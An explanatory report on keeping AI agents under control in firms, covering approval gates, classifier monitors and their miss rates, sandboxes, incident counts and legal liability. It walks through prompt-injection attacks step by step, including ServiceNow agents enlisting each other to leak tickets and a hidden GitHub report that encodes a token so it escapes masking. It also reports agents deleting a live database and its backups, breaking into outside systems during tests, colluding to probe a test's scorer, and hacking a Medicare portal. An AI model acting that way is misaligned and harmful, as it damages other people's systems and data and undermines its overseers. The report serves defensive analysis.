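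One way to get down to that number is to require approval only for irreversible actions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent making 500 calls a day would need four approvals a day. But Claude itself classified the calls, and almost half came from software engineering, where programmers can often restore an earlier version. The share would be much higher for an assistant that regularly sends email.

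The firm would also have to decide which actions count as irreversible. Any action that sends data outside the firm should qualify, even a web search that contains a client's name.

New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the work and step in when it goes wrong, instead of approving each action. This suits a long programming job, but an employee who notices a bad email only after the agent has sent it is too late to stop it.

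*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes ways to keep reviewers attentive, including deliberate delays, checks on the quality of approvals and moving people between tasks. It also recommends that the person who approves an action should not benefit from it. At the firm, a colleague with no stake in the employee's deadline could approve unusual messages, though customers would wait longer for replies.

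### Letting another model decide

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, sends risky actions to a classifier. Like the best classifier in Google's tests, it compares the proposed action with the user's messages and does not receive the documents the agent has read. It does not receive the agent's explanations either. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions.

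In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a reviewer like these would have raised the share caught to only 89.6%.

The results on real work are less impressive. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which its agent had gone beyond its instructions, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

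*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous requests, found that auto mode's miss rate was well above 17%, partly because the classifier does not check edits to files in the user's project. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code also worked, despite auto mode's perfect score in a fixed test. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that a classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but he wants more independent confirmation that it stops injections.

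OpenAI combines automated review with a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The automated reviewer examined the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases. In the other three it stopped to ask the user, who therefore had to answer three requests instead of 720.

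In tests with artificial examples, OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent had overstepped without any attacker involved. OpenAI's testers also misled the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues say nobody should treat it as a guarantee. Anthropic likewise says auto mode does not replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

To test how well careful human review works, researchers could run a trial in an ordinary firm, with people doing their own jobs. They would assign some employees to approve every action and others to approve only irreversible ones, then occasionally insert a dangerous request that could not run. They would vary the wording of the requests, count the legitimate actions that people refused, and give the same requests to an automated reviewer. If people who saw only a few clear requests still approved most of the dangerous ones, a firm should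 stop counting approval as a serious barrier.

### Sandboxes that need no approval

Anthropic explains that a sandbox has to restrict both files and network traffic. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any file it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and then reach the network. Codex has network access turned off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

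Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced approval requests by 84%. Anthropic chose a stricter design for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, because it does not expect ordinary office staff to judge computer commands. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that can open only the folders the user has selected.

In a test by outside researchers, hidden instructions in a file led Cowork to upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because Cowork needs access to Anthropic's service to work. Anthropic now blocks requests to that service unless they carry the login issued for that session. The virtual machine also prevented customers' security software from monitoring the agent's activity inside it.

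Running the mail assistant in a sandbox can protect the employee's computer, but mail has to leave the sandbox, so the firm would still need its list of permitted recipients.

### Whether firms keep permissions narrow

People who can change an agent's permissions often widen them to avoid interruptions. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything, such as running any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found similarly broad rules among OpenAI's own staff.

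These figures describe programmers who control their own settings. The following four surveys cover agents across whole organisations, but their sponsors all sell security or identity products.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, conducted two of the four surveys. Token Security provided money for the first and helped write its questions. IT Brief UK reports that survey's finding on retired agents. The Alliance conducted the second for Aembit. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* discloses Aembit's role, and Security Point Break (2026) describes the survey's sample. Cequence Security and Enterprise Management Associates conducted the third, which Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence*. The fourth, Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, covers the views of chief information security officers.

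| Sponsor | Respondents | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Token Security | 418, in January 2026 | 82% of organisations had unknown agents; 21% had a formal process for retiring agents |
| Aembit | 228 IT and security professionals, in January 2026 | Nearly three-quarters said agents often get more access than they need; 22% applied access controls to agents very consistently |
| Cequence Security | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 staff | 33% gave agents least-privilege access |
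| Okta | Chief information security officers | 26% could revoke an agent's access within minutes; 5% could not identify or stop a rogue AI system |

The surveys' sponsors benefit from alarming answers, and the questions are broad enough to allow them. A large company may count among the 82% because of a single forgotten test agent. Cequence's sample included organisations that were still evaluating agents, and some of those organisations may have had few permissions to restrict.

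The answers also conflict. In the Aembit survey, 57% of respondents had moderate or high confidence that their agents' access was properly limited, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026). Yet nearly three-quarters said that agents often get too much access, so roughly 30% or more must have given both answers. Some of them may have been thinking of other companies' agents. The surveys make it likely that many organisations lack tight control of their agents, but none of the percentages is reliable enough to base plans on.

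Narrow permissions also prevent agents from completing some tasks. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested classifiers that choose an agent's permissions for each task. One classifier removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Another, based on Claude Haiku, did so in 11%, but it left more unnecessary access in place. CaMeL's policies also reduced the number of tasks completed. If the agent can ask a person for the missing permission, tighter limits lead to more approval requests.

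System records would be better evidence than opinions of whether these controls work. An outside auditor could compare an organisation's register of agents with the accounts that actually log in, and each agent's permissions with those it used over several months. To test revocation, the auditor could give the organisation an unannounced order to stop an agent, then time how long each connected system continued to accept the agent's login.

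### Whether bans push staff towards unapproved tools

If a firm forbids its assistant to open contracts, an employee in a hurry might paste one into a personal chatbot account. Security staff call the use of AI tools without the employer's approval "shadow AI". The firm would have no log of what happened and no way to cancel the access. Critics argue that strict bans are counterproductive for this reason.

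Many programmers turn off an agent's safeguards when its requests for approval become annoying, which gives the argument some support. According to Anthropic, Gusto adopted auto mode because frequent requests were pushing its engineers to do this. But these engineers were changing the settings of an approved tool, which is easier and probably feels less serious than taking company data to a forbidden one.

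Okta found extensive shadow AI at 13% of organisations overall and at 25% of those it classed as "reactive", which have the least developed controls. These figures do not test the effect of a ban, because Okta's classes measure how well an organisation manages identities and access. The higher rate among reactive organisations might suggest that strictness is not the main cause of shadow AI, but a well-managed organisation may be quite permissive about AI.

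A large employer could test whether a ban drives staff to outside AI services by introducing it in randomly chosen departments first and comparing their use of those services with that of the other departments. Network logs would miss use on personal phones, so the employer would also need an anonymous survey. Some of the departments with a ban should also get a restricted but approved assistant. If unapproved use rose only in the departments that had a ban and no assistant, the lack of an alternative would be the problem, and the employer could keep its restrictions as long as it gave staff a tool they could use.

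## How much harm has been done so far

The public record of attacks on AI agents is shorter than one might expect, given how loosely many organisations control them. When OWASP compared its 2026 vote on the top risks with records of incidents, prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten by number of recorded incidents alone, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

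OWASP collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI. It then built classifiers to sort the records by type of risk, and 6,639 records contained enough detail to be sorted. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list of risks, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years the project had enough data to affect its decisions.

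The vote still counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project's leaders did not want a single unusual year of data to outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners, but they did want the data to change an entry's rank when it differed widely from the vote. For example, misinformation, which covers wrong output that people or other software rely on, came near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident records, and OWASP moved it from ninth place to seventh.

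According to Invicti, the vote and the records gave consistent results for data leakage and excessive agency. The records therefore lend some support to excessive agency's rise to third place, which doesn't rest on practitioners' worries alone. Prompt injection ranks first because of the vote.

However, the records are a poor measure of harm. A vulnerability database lists flaws, and researchers often find these before any criminal is known to have exploited them, as with EchoLeak. The records may also undercount prompt injection. Microsoft catalogued one Copilot flaw as a command injection that could disclose information, so a classifier could reasonably file it under either prompt injection or data leakage. If OWASP's classifiers often filed such flaws by outcome rather than by method, their count of injections is too low.

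Other collections have similar problems. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset with 7,725 entries, counts vulnerabilities, researchers' demonstrations and test findings as incidents, along with real attacks. It has an entry for each type of attack that one automated scanner can try. Adversa AI, a security company, claimed in 2025 that simple prompts had caused 35% of all real-world AI security incidents. That figure and OWASP's count almost certainly measure different things.

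Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) records realised harm only if a real party suffered real consequences because of an AI agent, and it labels demonstrations separately. Enkrypt AI warns that its counts "track who publishes, not who gets attacked". The registry also does not estimate the rate of incidents per deployed agent, which is the figure a firm would most like to have.

### Why so few injections appear in the records

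OWASP's explanation is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". It calls this a "defense effect".

This is plausible, since the best models now resist injection much better than older ones. But organisations also work hard to prevent data leaks, and leaks rank about as high in the incident records as in the vote. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If he is right, more attacks should be getting through, unless defences outside the model are stopping them.

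Incident counts cannot show whether OWASP's explanation is right. It fits almost any count, since a high one would suggest that injection is dangerous and a low one would suggest that defences are working.

There are at least three other possible explanations: few attackers try, victims do not notice, or victims do not report what they notice. The number of successful attacks on the public record is roughly

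attempts × share that succeed × share that victims notice × share of those that they report

Suppose attackers make a million attempts and 0.1% succeed. If victims notice a tenth of the 1,000 successful attacks and report a tenth of those they notice, there will be 10 public reports. There will also be 10 if attackers make 100 attempts, 20% succeed, and victims notice half of the 20 successful attacks and report all of those they notice.

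To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need evidence on each factor separately.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Defences stop most attacks | Vendors' logs show many serious attempts, nearly all blocked | The best models resist most attacks in tests |
| Few attackers try | Serious attempts are rare wherever researchers look, including in mailboxes | Serious attempts are rare on the public web and GitHub |
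| Victims do not notice | A search of old agent logs finds leaks that nobody knew about | EchoLeak and the Gemini calendar flaw gave the user little or no sign of the leak |
| Victims do not report | Confidential surveys or insurance claims show more cases than public databases | Reporting to public databases is mostly voluntary |

A firm could search its records of outgoing network traffic for unnoticed leaks. In laboratory tests in *Silent Egress* (2026), a small model contacted the attacker's server in almost nine out of ten attack trials, but never in 120 runs with harmless pages. Such a search would miss a leak like the one through Gemini's calendar.

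Some evidence suggests that reporting is patchy. MIT, which analyses reports from a public database of AI incidents, warns that voluntary reporting makes the data somewhat unrepresentative. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public documents, of which 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies in an early 2026 assessment shared two more anonymously. Anthropic may simply publish more than others, so these numbers do not mean that its agents misbehave more.

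### Planted instructions on the web and GitHub

Researchers can check directly whether attackers are attempting prompt injection by searching public web pages for planted instructions. In April 2026, Google published a study of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages each month. Google's researchers searched for well-known injection phrases, such as "if you are an AI", used Gemini to judge the intent of each match, and then checked the results by hand. Most initial matches were harmless, and many came from articles about prompt injection.

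Many of the real injections were also fairly harmless. Some were pranks that told an assistant to change its tone, and others promoted a business or told AI agents to stay away. One was designed to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading.

Google found a small number of attempts to steal data, including one that was evidently a website author's experiment. Several sites contained commands to delete the files on the user's computer, but Google thought these commands were unlikely to work. It gave no totals. It did not find many advanced attacks, such as ones using the data-theft prompts that researchers published in 2025.

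The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use agents to automate their own work. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers Google's study and one by the security company Forcepoint. The headline is stronger than Google's findings, which describe attackers who are still experimenting.

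For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl and found injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Data from two services that scan the internet for connected computers brought the total to 15,387 injections. Nearly four in five were in the site operators' own content.

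Only 13 of the injections were attempts to extract data, and nine of those targeted only the AI system's hidden instructions. Another 157 contained commands, such as one to delete a database table. By far the largest group was designed to make AI systems produce junk, such as random numbers. Thousands more were meant to protect content from automated copying or to expose bots, which suggests that website owners use injection mainly against companies that collect their pages.

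Khodayari and colleagues then ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Smaller models followed the planted instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. The rate fell to about 1% or less when the researchers kept the page's structure, probably because the models could detect that the instruction was in a comment or a header. The models only had to write summaries, so these trials provide little evidence of the damage a successful injection would cause.

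GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs, is more tempting to attackers because anyone with an account can post there, and many projects use agents that read the posts and hold passwords or tokens. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments for text that GitHub does not display but an agent can read. They found 2,281 items with hidden text meant for AI agents. Two-thirds came from projects using hidden notes to coordinate their own agents. Only 43 were attacks on someone else's agent, or about one in every 3.3 million items searched.

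The attackers were selective. More than half of the attacks targeted agents that project maintainers used to sort, review or test contributions. About one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker must have studied the project first. If attackers had chosen their targets at random, a project that received 10,000 posts a year would be attacked about once every 330 years.

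One attack in July 2026 targeted the project behind Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works in the terminal. The attack used what looked like an ordinary bug report about a crash, but the report contained hidden instructions for the agent that the project used to find duplicate reports. The agent was instructed to copy a GitHub access token into a variable with an innocent-looking name, and the token would have leaked if a later step printed that variable. The agent was also instructed to encode the token, which would have prevented GitHub from automatically masking it.

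Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks outside GitHub on five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none worked after the researchers removed the hidden comments. The replay cannot show whether the original attacks succeeded. Both work at Radware, a security company that has little to gain from finding that attacks are rare, which makes that finding fairly credible.

All three searches probably missed the best attacks. Google searched for stock phrases, as did Khodayari and colleagues, so both would probably have missed an email worded as ordinarily as the EchoLeak one. Nakibly and Babo tried a phrase search on a month of GitHub posts and rejected 116 of the 123 candidates as false alarms. Searching for hidden text worked much better, but it cannot find an instruction in plain view, such as the one in Miggo's calendar invitation.

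None of the searches covered private mailboxes, calendars or company documents. The firm's mail assistant reads all three, and a thief would have more reason to plant instructions there than on a public page that an agent may never visit.

Still, the searches cast doubt on OWASP's explanation. A defence can stop an agent from obeying a planted instruction, but it does not remove the instruction from the page, so if attackers were trying hard and failing, researchers should find many serious attempts. At least on the public web and GitHub, the low number of recorded injections seems to have a lot to do with a lack of attackers. Good defences may be part of the reason so few try, since criminals have little incentive to attempt something they expect to fail.

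### Losses caused by attackers

In some of the largest cases of serious harm involving AI agents, the attackers used their own agents rather than those of the organisations they targeted. According to Claw Times' summary of an OWASP review of incidents in early 2026, attackers used Claude and other AI tools against Mexican government agencies, exposing about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* lists an earlier campaign in which a group linked to the Chinese state reportedly used Claude Code to automate 80–90% of its work against roughly 30 targets.

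OWASP classed the Mexican case under excessive agency and data leakage, among other headings, but the victims could have suffered these attacks without deploying any agent themselves. The cases count as harm done with AI, but they provide little evidence of how dangerous it is to give an assistant access to a mailbox.

Adversa AI claims that some attacks using simple prompts led to losses of more than $100,000. It also mentions agents that made unauthorised cryptocurrency transfers. Adversa AI sells protection against such attacks, so its claims need independent confirmation.

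AI Era's *Incidents Index* lists several cases from early 2026 that may involve real harm, including a prompt injection called "Clinejection" in February and an agent breach at Meta in March that exposed the company's code. The index gives only a date, a name and a category for each, which is too little to establish what anyone lost.

There is little evidence that prompt injection of agents has caused large losses. EchoLeak and the Gemini calendar flaw have no known victims. But data theft can go unnoticed because copying leaves the original in place. A firm whose price list is copied may find out only when a competitor undercuts its prices, if at all.

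### Damage without an attacker

Accidents are easier to document because people notice when their data disappears. In April 2026, a coding agent doing a routine task at PocketOS, which makes car-rental software, deleted the live database and then the backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage and the loss of reservations and customer records.

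PocketOS may have recovered more than the OECD's summary suggests, because the summary is AI-generated, like the one that overstated the Replit loss. Even so, PocketOS's customers went without their rental system for more than a day. The agent could also delete the backups, so the company lost a safeguard meant to limit this kind of accident.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) reviewed 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 as relevant to businesses. In 188 of these (55%), an autonomous system caused the harm without any attacker.

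This count does not prove that accidents cause more harm than attacks, because it does not weigh incidents by cost and relies on public reports, which probably include a much larger share of deleted databases than of quiet thefts. Halamish and Tokarev published it through Cyera, a company that sells data security, so they benefit from a broad definition of damage. But the result fits OWASP's records, in which excessive agency ranks high and prompt injection does not. A firm that protects its agents only against planted instructions would ignore much of the reported harm.

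### Break-ins by agents under test

In 2026, AI developers' own agents also broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The breaches involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and happened in misconfigured tests dating back to April. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems. The AI Incident Database describes the case involving Opus 4.7 as a compromise of a company's production infrastructure.

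The same month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A METR investigation published in August 2026 found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

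These incidents harmed organisations that had not agreed to take part, but they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary deployment will go wrong. In a cybersecurity test, the developer gives an agent tools for breaking into computers and a higher score for succeeding, whereas the firm's mail assistant has a request about a delivery date and a few tools for handling mail. Developers also run very large numbers of tests, including on models the public cannot use, so a firm cannot estimate its own agent's failure rate from a handful of breaches.

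The incidents are stronger evidence about isolation. Anthropic and OpenAI have more experience with these agents than almost any of their customers, and their agents still reached systems that the tests should have kept out of reach. A firm that relies on a sandbox should therefore try to get data out of it before giving an agent anything confidential.

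## Who is answerable when an agent leaks or destroys data

When an agent leaks a customer's data, the vendor can argue that the customer decided what the agent could open and do. The customer can reply that it cannot inspect or repair the model. Responsibility is easy to assign in some cases. Only Microsoft could fix the EchoLeak vulnerability, for example, while a firm that connects its mail assistant to every employee's files has made that choice itself. Responsibility is harder to assign when the vendor chose a risky default setting and the customer never changed it.

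### The ServiceNow case

ServiceNow sells software that organisations use to manage support requests, which it stores as tickets. Its AI product, Now Assist, includes agents that can pass work to one another. In 2025 Aaron Costello, then head of research at the security company AppOmni, showed that text in a ticket could make one agent enlist another and leak confidential records.

Agents could enlist each other if the underlying model supported it, they belonged to the same team and each was marked as "discoverable". All three conditions were met by default. Publishing several agents to the same chat channel put them in one team and made them discoverable, often without the customer realising. A background component called the Orchestrator looked for a suitable agent whenever a task needed one.

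Costello's test went as follows.

1. He created a user who could open tickets but could not read other people's.
2. As that user, he opened a ticket with instructions in its description. Any agent reading it was to copy the description of another ticket, which the user had no right to see, into this one. If the agent could not do this itself, it was to look for agents that could.
3. An administrator used an agent that categorises tickets, and it read the description. This agent could read and summarise tickets but not change them.
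4. The system brought in a second agent, which could read and update records. Now Assist agents normally run with the privileges of whoever started the conversation, so both agents had the administrator's.
5. The second agent copied the confidential text into the new ticket, where the low-privileged user could read it.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email data out. A customer who checked only the categorising agent would have found nothing alarming, because the dangerous tools belonged to another agent on its team.

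ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended. It updated its documentation but said it would not change the product, according to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*. It also emailed customers about the risk but left the feature on by default, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. Costello told The Hacker News, in *ServiceNow AI agents can be tricked* (2025), that the behaviour was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of the default settings.

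ServiceNow has a reasonable case. It sells agents that divide up a job, and customers had ways to protect themselves. The attack works only when tools run without supervision, so customers can require a person's approval before an agent changes a record or sends an email. They can also put harmless agents and powerful ones in separate teams. Costello told AdExchanger that a human in the loop was the only fix, but his write-up also recommends separate teams to limit the damage.

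The weakness in ServiceNow's position is that the feature is on by default. A customer can only change a setting it knows about, and Costello says that even administrators are mostly unaware of the components that connect the agents. He wants the feature to stay off until a customer switches it on. That would inconvenience new customers very little, but switching it off for existing customers could break work that already depends on it. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for this kind of attack, so it gains from the publicity, but ServiceNow did not dispute what the agents did.

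### What a vulnerability number means

Costello's team also found BodySnatcher, a ServiceNow flaw that let an attacker with no account impersonate a user whose email address they knew. ServiceNow fixed it quickly. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), as the title of Costello's *BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420)* shows. The behaviour that ServiceNow called intended apparently has no CVE entry.

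A CVE number gives everyone the same name for a flaw. Security teams use the numbers to find known flaws in their systems and decide which to repair first, and some contracts set deadlines for repairs. Many large vendors assign the numbers for their own products, so the vendor often decides first whether something is a vulnerability. A researcher can dispute that decision, but if the flaw gets no number, a customer that relies on automated scans for known vulnerabilities may never hear of it.

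The two ServiceNow findings show how much the decision depends on how the behaviour is described. One allowed strangers to log in as a customer's staff, which no customer wants. ServiceNow described the other as agents cooperating, which customers do want. But it is equally accurate to say that a low-privileged user's text could direct an administrator's agents, and presumably no customer wants that.

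CVE numbers work best for flaws that a vendor can fix with a software update, and prompt injection only partly fits that description. EchoLeak's CVE number refers to one way of getting data out of Copilot, and fixing that flaw did not make the model immune to planted instructions. Copilot's customers had nothing to install, so for them the number was mainly a notice that they had been at risk. Repairing an injection flaw therefore closes one route of attack, and a product with no CVE numbers is not necessarily safe.

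### What European law asks of the deploying organisation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers personal data, which is information about identifiable people. This includes the firm's salary file but probably not its price list. Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. A firm that deploys an agent on its own staff and customer records will usually be the controller, and the vendor that runs the agent will often be a processor.

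Both must take security measures that suit the risk (Article 32). Which measures are suitable depends partly on the state of the art and the cost, so the law does not require perfect security. A personal data breach includes accidental loss or destruction as well as theft. A database deletion like Replit's would therefore count if the records concerned people, even with no attacker.

The controller must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk (Article 33). A processor must tell the controller without undue delay. If the risk to people is high, the controller must usually tell them too (Article 34). A controller or processor that fails in these duties can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

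A person harmed by a breach can also claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR. The vendor, as processor, is liable only if it broke the duties the GDPR places on processors or acted against the controller's lawful instructions. If the vendor and the customer are both responsible, the person can recover the full amount from either one, and that company can then reclaim the other's share.

In a 2023 ruling on a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency (case C-340/21), the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not in itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the data controller has to prove it was adequate. If a stranger's email led the mail assistant to leak the salary file, the firm would have to explain why an assistant that reads strangers' mail could open that file. It could hardly say that nobody had foreseen such an attack, because bodies such as OWASP and the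 NCSC have publicly warned of the risk for years.

The EU's AI Act adds cybersecurity duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants. Article 15 requires such systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. A hidden line in a CV that raises the applicant's score seems to count as such an attempt, though the article does not name prompt injection. This duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The deploying organisation must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 26).

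Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, days before many were due to start, as National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. An ordinary mail assistant would probably not count as high-risk even then, but the GDPR already applies to it.

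### Rulings, contracts and insurance

There seems to be no published court ruling or fine that settles who pays when a company's agent leaks or deletes data. The nearest well-known decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerned a chatbot that gave a passenger wrong information about fares. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him, rejecting its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision supports holding a company to what its AI system tells customers, but the tribunal did not consider how a company and its vendor should share a loss.

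Contracts will often decide who is answerable, and software contracts commonly cap what the vendor has to pay. The GDPR requires a controller's contract with a processor to cover security, audits and help with breaches. It does not require the vendor to warn customers when a default setting changes, or to hand over a full record of what the model read. A firm that wants either should ask for it before signing. No standard clause on losses from prompt injection seems to have emerged.

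Insurance is similarly unsettled. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies since January 2026. These apply to AI broadly, and no widely used exclusion seems to single out agents. Firms usually insure against data theft through a separate cyber policy, so a firm should ask its insurer whether "unauthorised access" in that policy includes a leak by an agent that used a valid login.

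### The Medicare portal

An agent can harm someone who is neither its vendor's customer nor its user. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

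Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in the Australian parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency and turned to the Medicare portal. It found a way to make the server run instructions that it sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed its files and created a small test file.

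No account mentions a planted instruction, so this looks like excessive agency without injection. A list of permitted addresses might not have helped, since an agent researching Medicare spending would have good reason to visit the Medicare statistics site.

The portal held mainly aggregate statistics, and the government called the direct impact minor. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. But Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* lists credentials among the data the agent retrieved, and the public accounts do not resolve the contradiction.

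OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but also wanted to know why the government's systems had not detected the intrusion.

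OpenAI had built and deployed the agent itself, so it could not blame a customer's permissions. Prosecution still looked difficult. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, said that an agent has no legal personality and so cannot intend anything. A prosecutor would have to prove the intention or knowledge of the company or a person behind it. By November, Australian police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

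The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) reports that civil lawsuits are possible in the United States, but that some experts think criminal cases would face an extremely high burden. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, would ask what the developer knew could happen and what guardrails it had. He compares the developer to a tiger owner who left the cage unlocked. The same questions could apply to a firm that deploys an agent. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that both developers and deployers could be liable.

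Australia now plans to change its law. In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, including one to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if a model it developed caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Prosecutors would then argue about the company's precautions instead of the agent's intentions. The government also wants AI companies to report such incidents quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that notification was currently voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

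The government plans to introduce its legislation in 2027. The proposals mainly cover companies that develop advanced models, so they may not settle what happens when an ordinary firm's agent breaks into someone else's website. They also leave website owners some of the work of protecting their sites. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the government has ordered a stocktake of its own systems by March 2027 to find weaknesses that agents could exploit.

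### What an organisation has to record

In the ServiceNow test, the agents acted with the administrator's privileges, so a simple log might show only that the administrator had updated a ticket. An investigator tracing the kind of error the six agencies warn about needs enough records to tell whether it came from a planted instruction, a careless request, a model's mistake or a bad setting.

| Question | Record that helps to answer it |
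|---|---|
| Who started the task? | The person's login and exact request |
| Could someone else's text have steered the agent? | Everything the model read at each step, with the source and author of each passage |
| Could the model have made the mistake unprompted? | The model's version and settings, so that someone can repeat the run |
| Who made the action possible? | The agent's permissions and team at the time, and whether a person or a default set them |
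| Did anyone approve it? | The approval request as the person saw it, and the answer |
| What did the agent actually do? | Logs from the mailbox, database or website that received its requests |

To establish the cause of the leak as well as the order of events, the firm can repeat the run many times on a copy of the system with dummy data. Suppose it runs the ServiceNow task 50 times with the instructions in the ticket and 50 times without them. If the agents copy the confidential text in 40 of the runs with the instructions and in none of the runs without them, the instructions almost certainly caused the leak. The firm needs the same version of the model to run this test, and the vendor may have replaced it.

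Even a clear result would not establish whether ServiceNow or its customer should have prevented the leak. That would depend on who chose the settings and what each side knew about them, so the customer should also keep the vendor's warnings and a dated record of its own changes.

The firm must keep all this for long enough, although logs full of personal data are a privacy risk. An organisation that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had no June logs left when OpenAI's email arrived.
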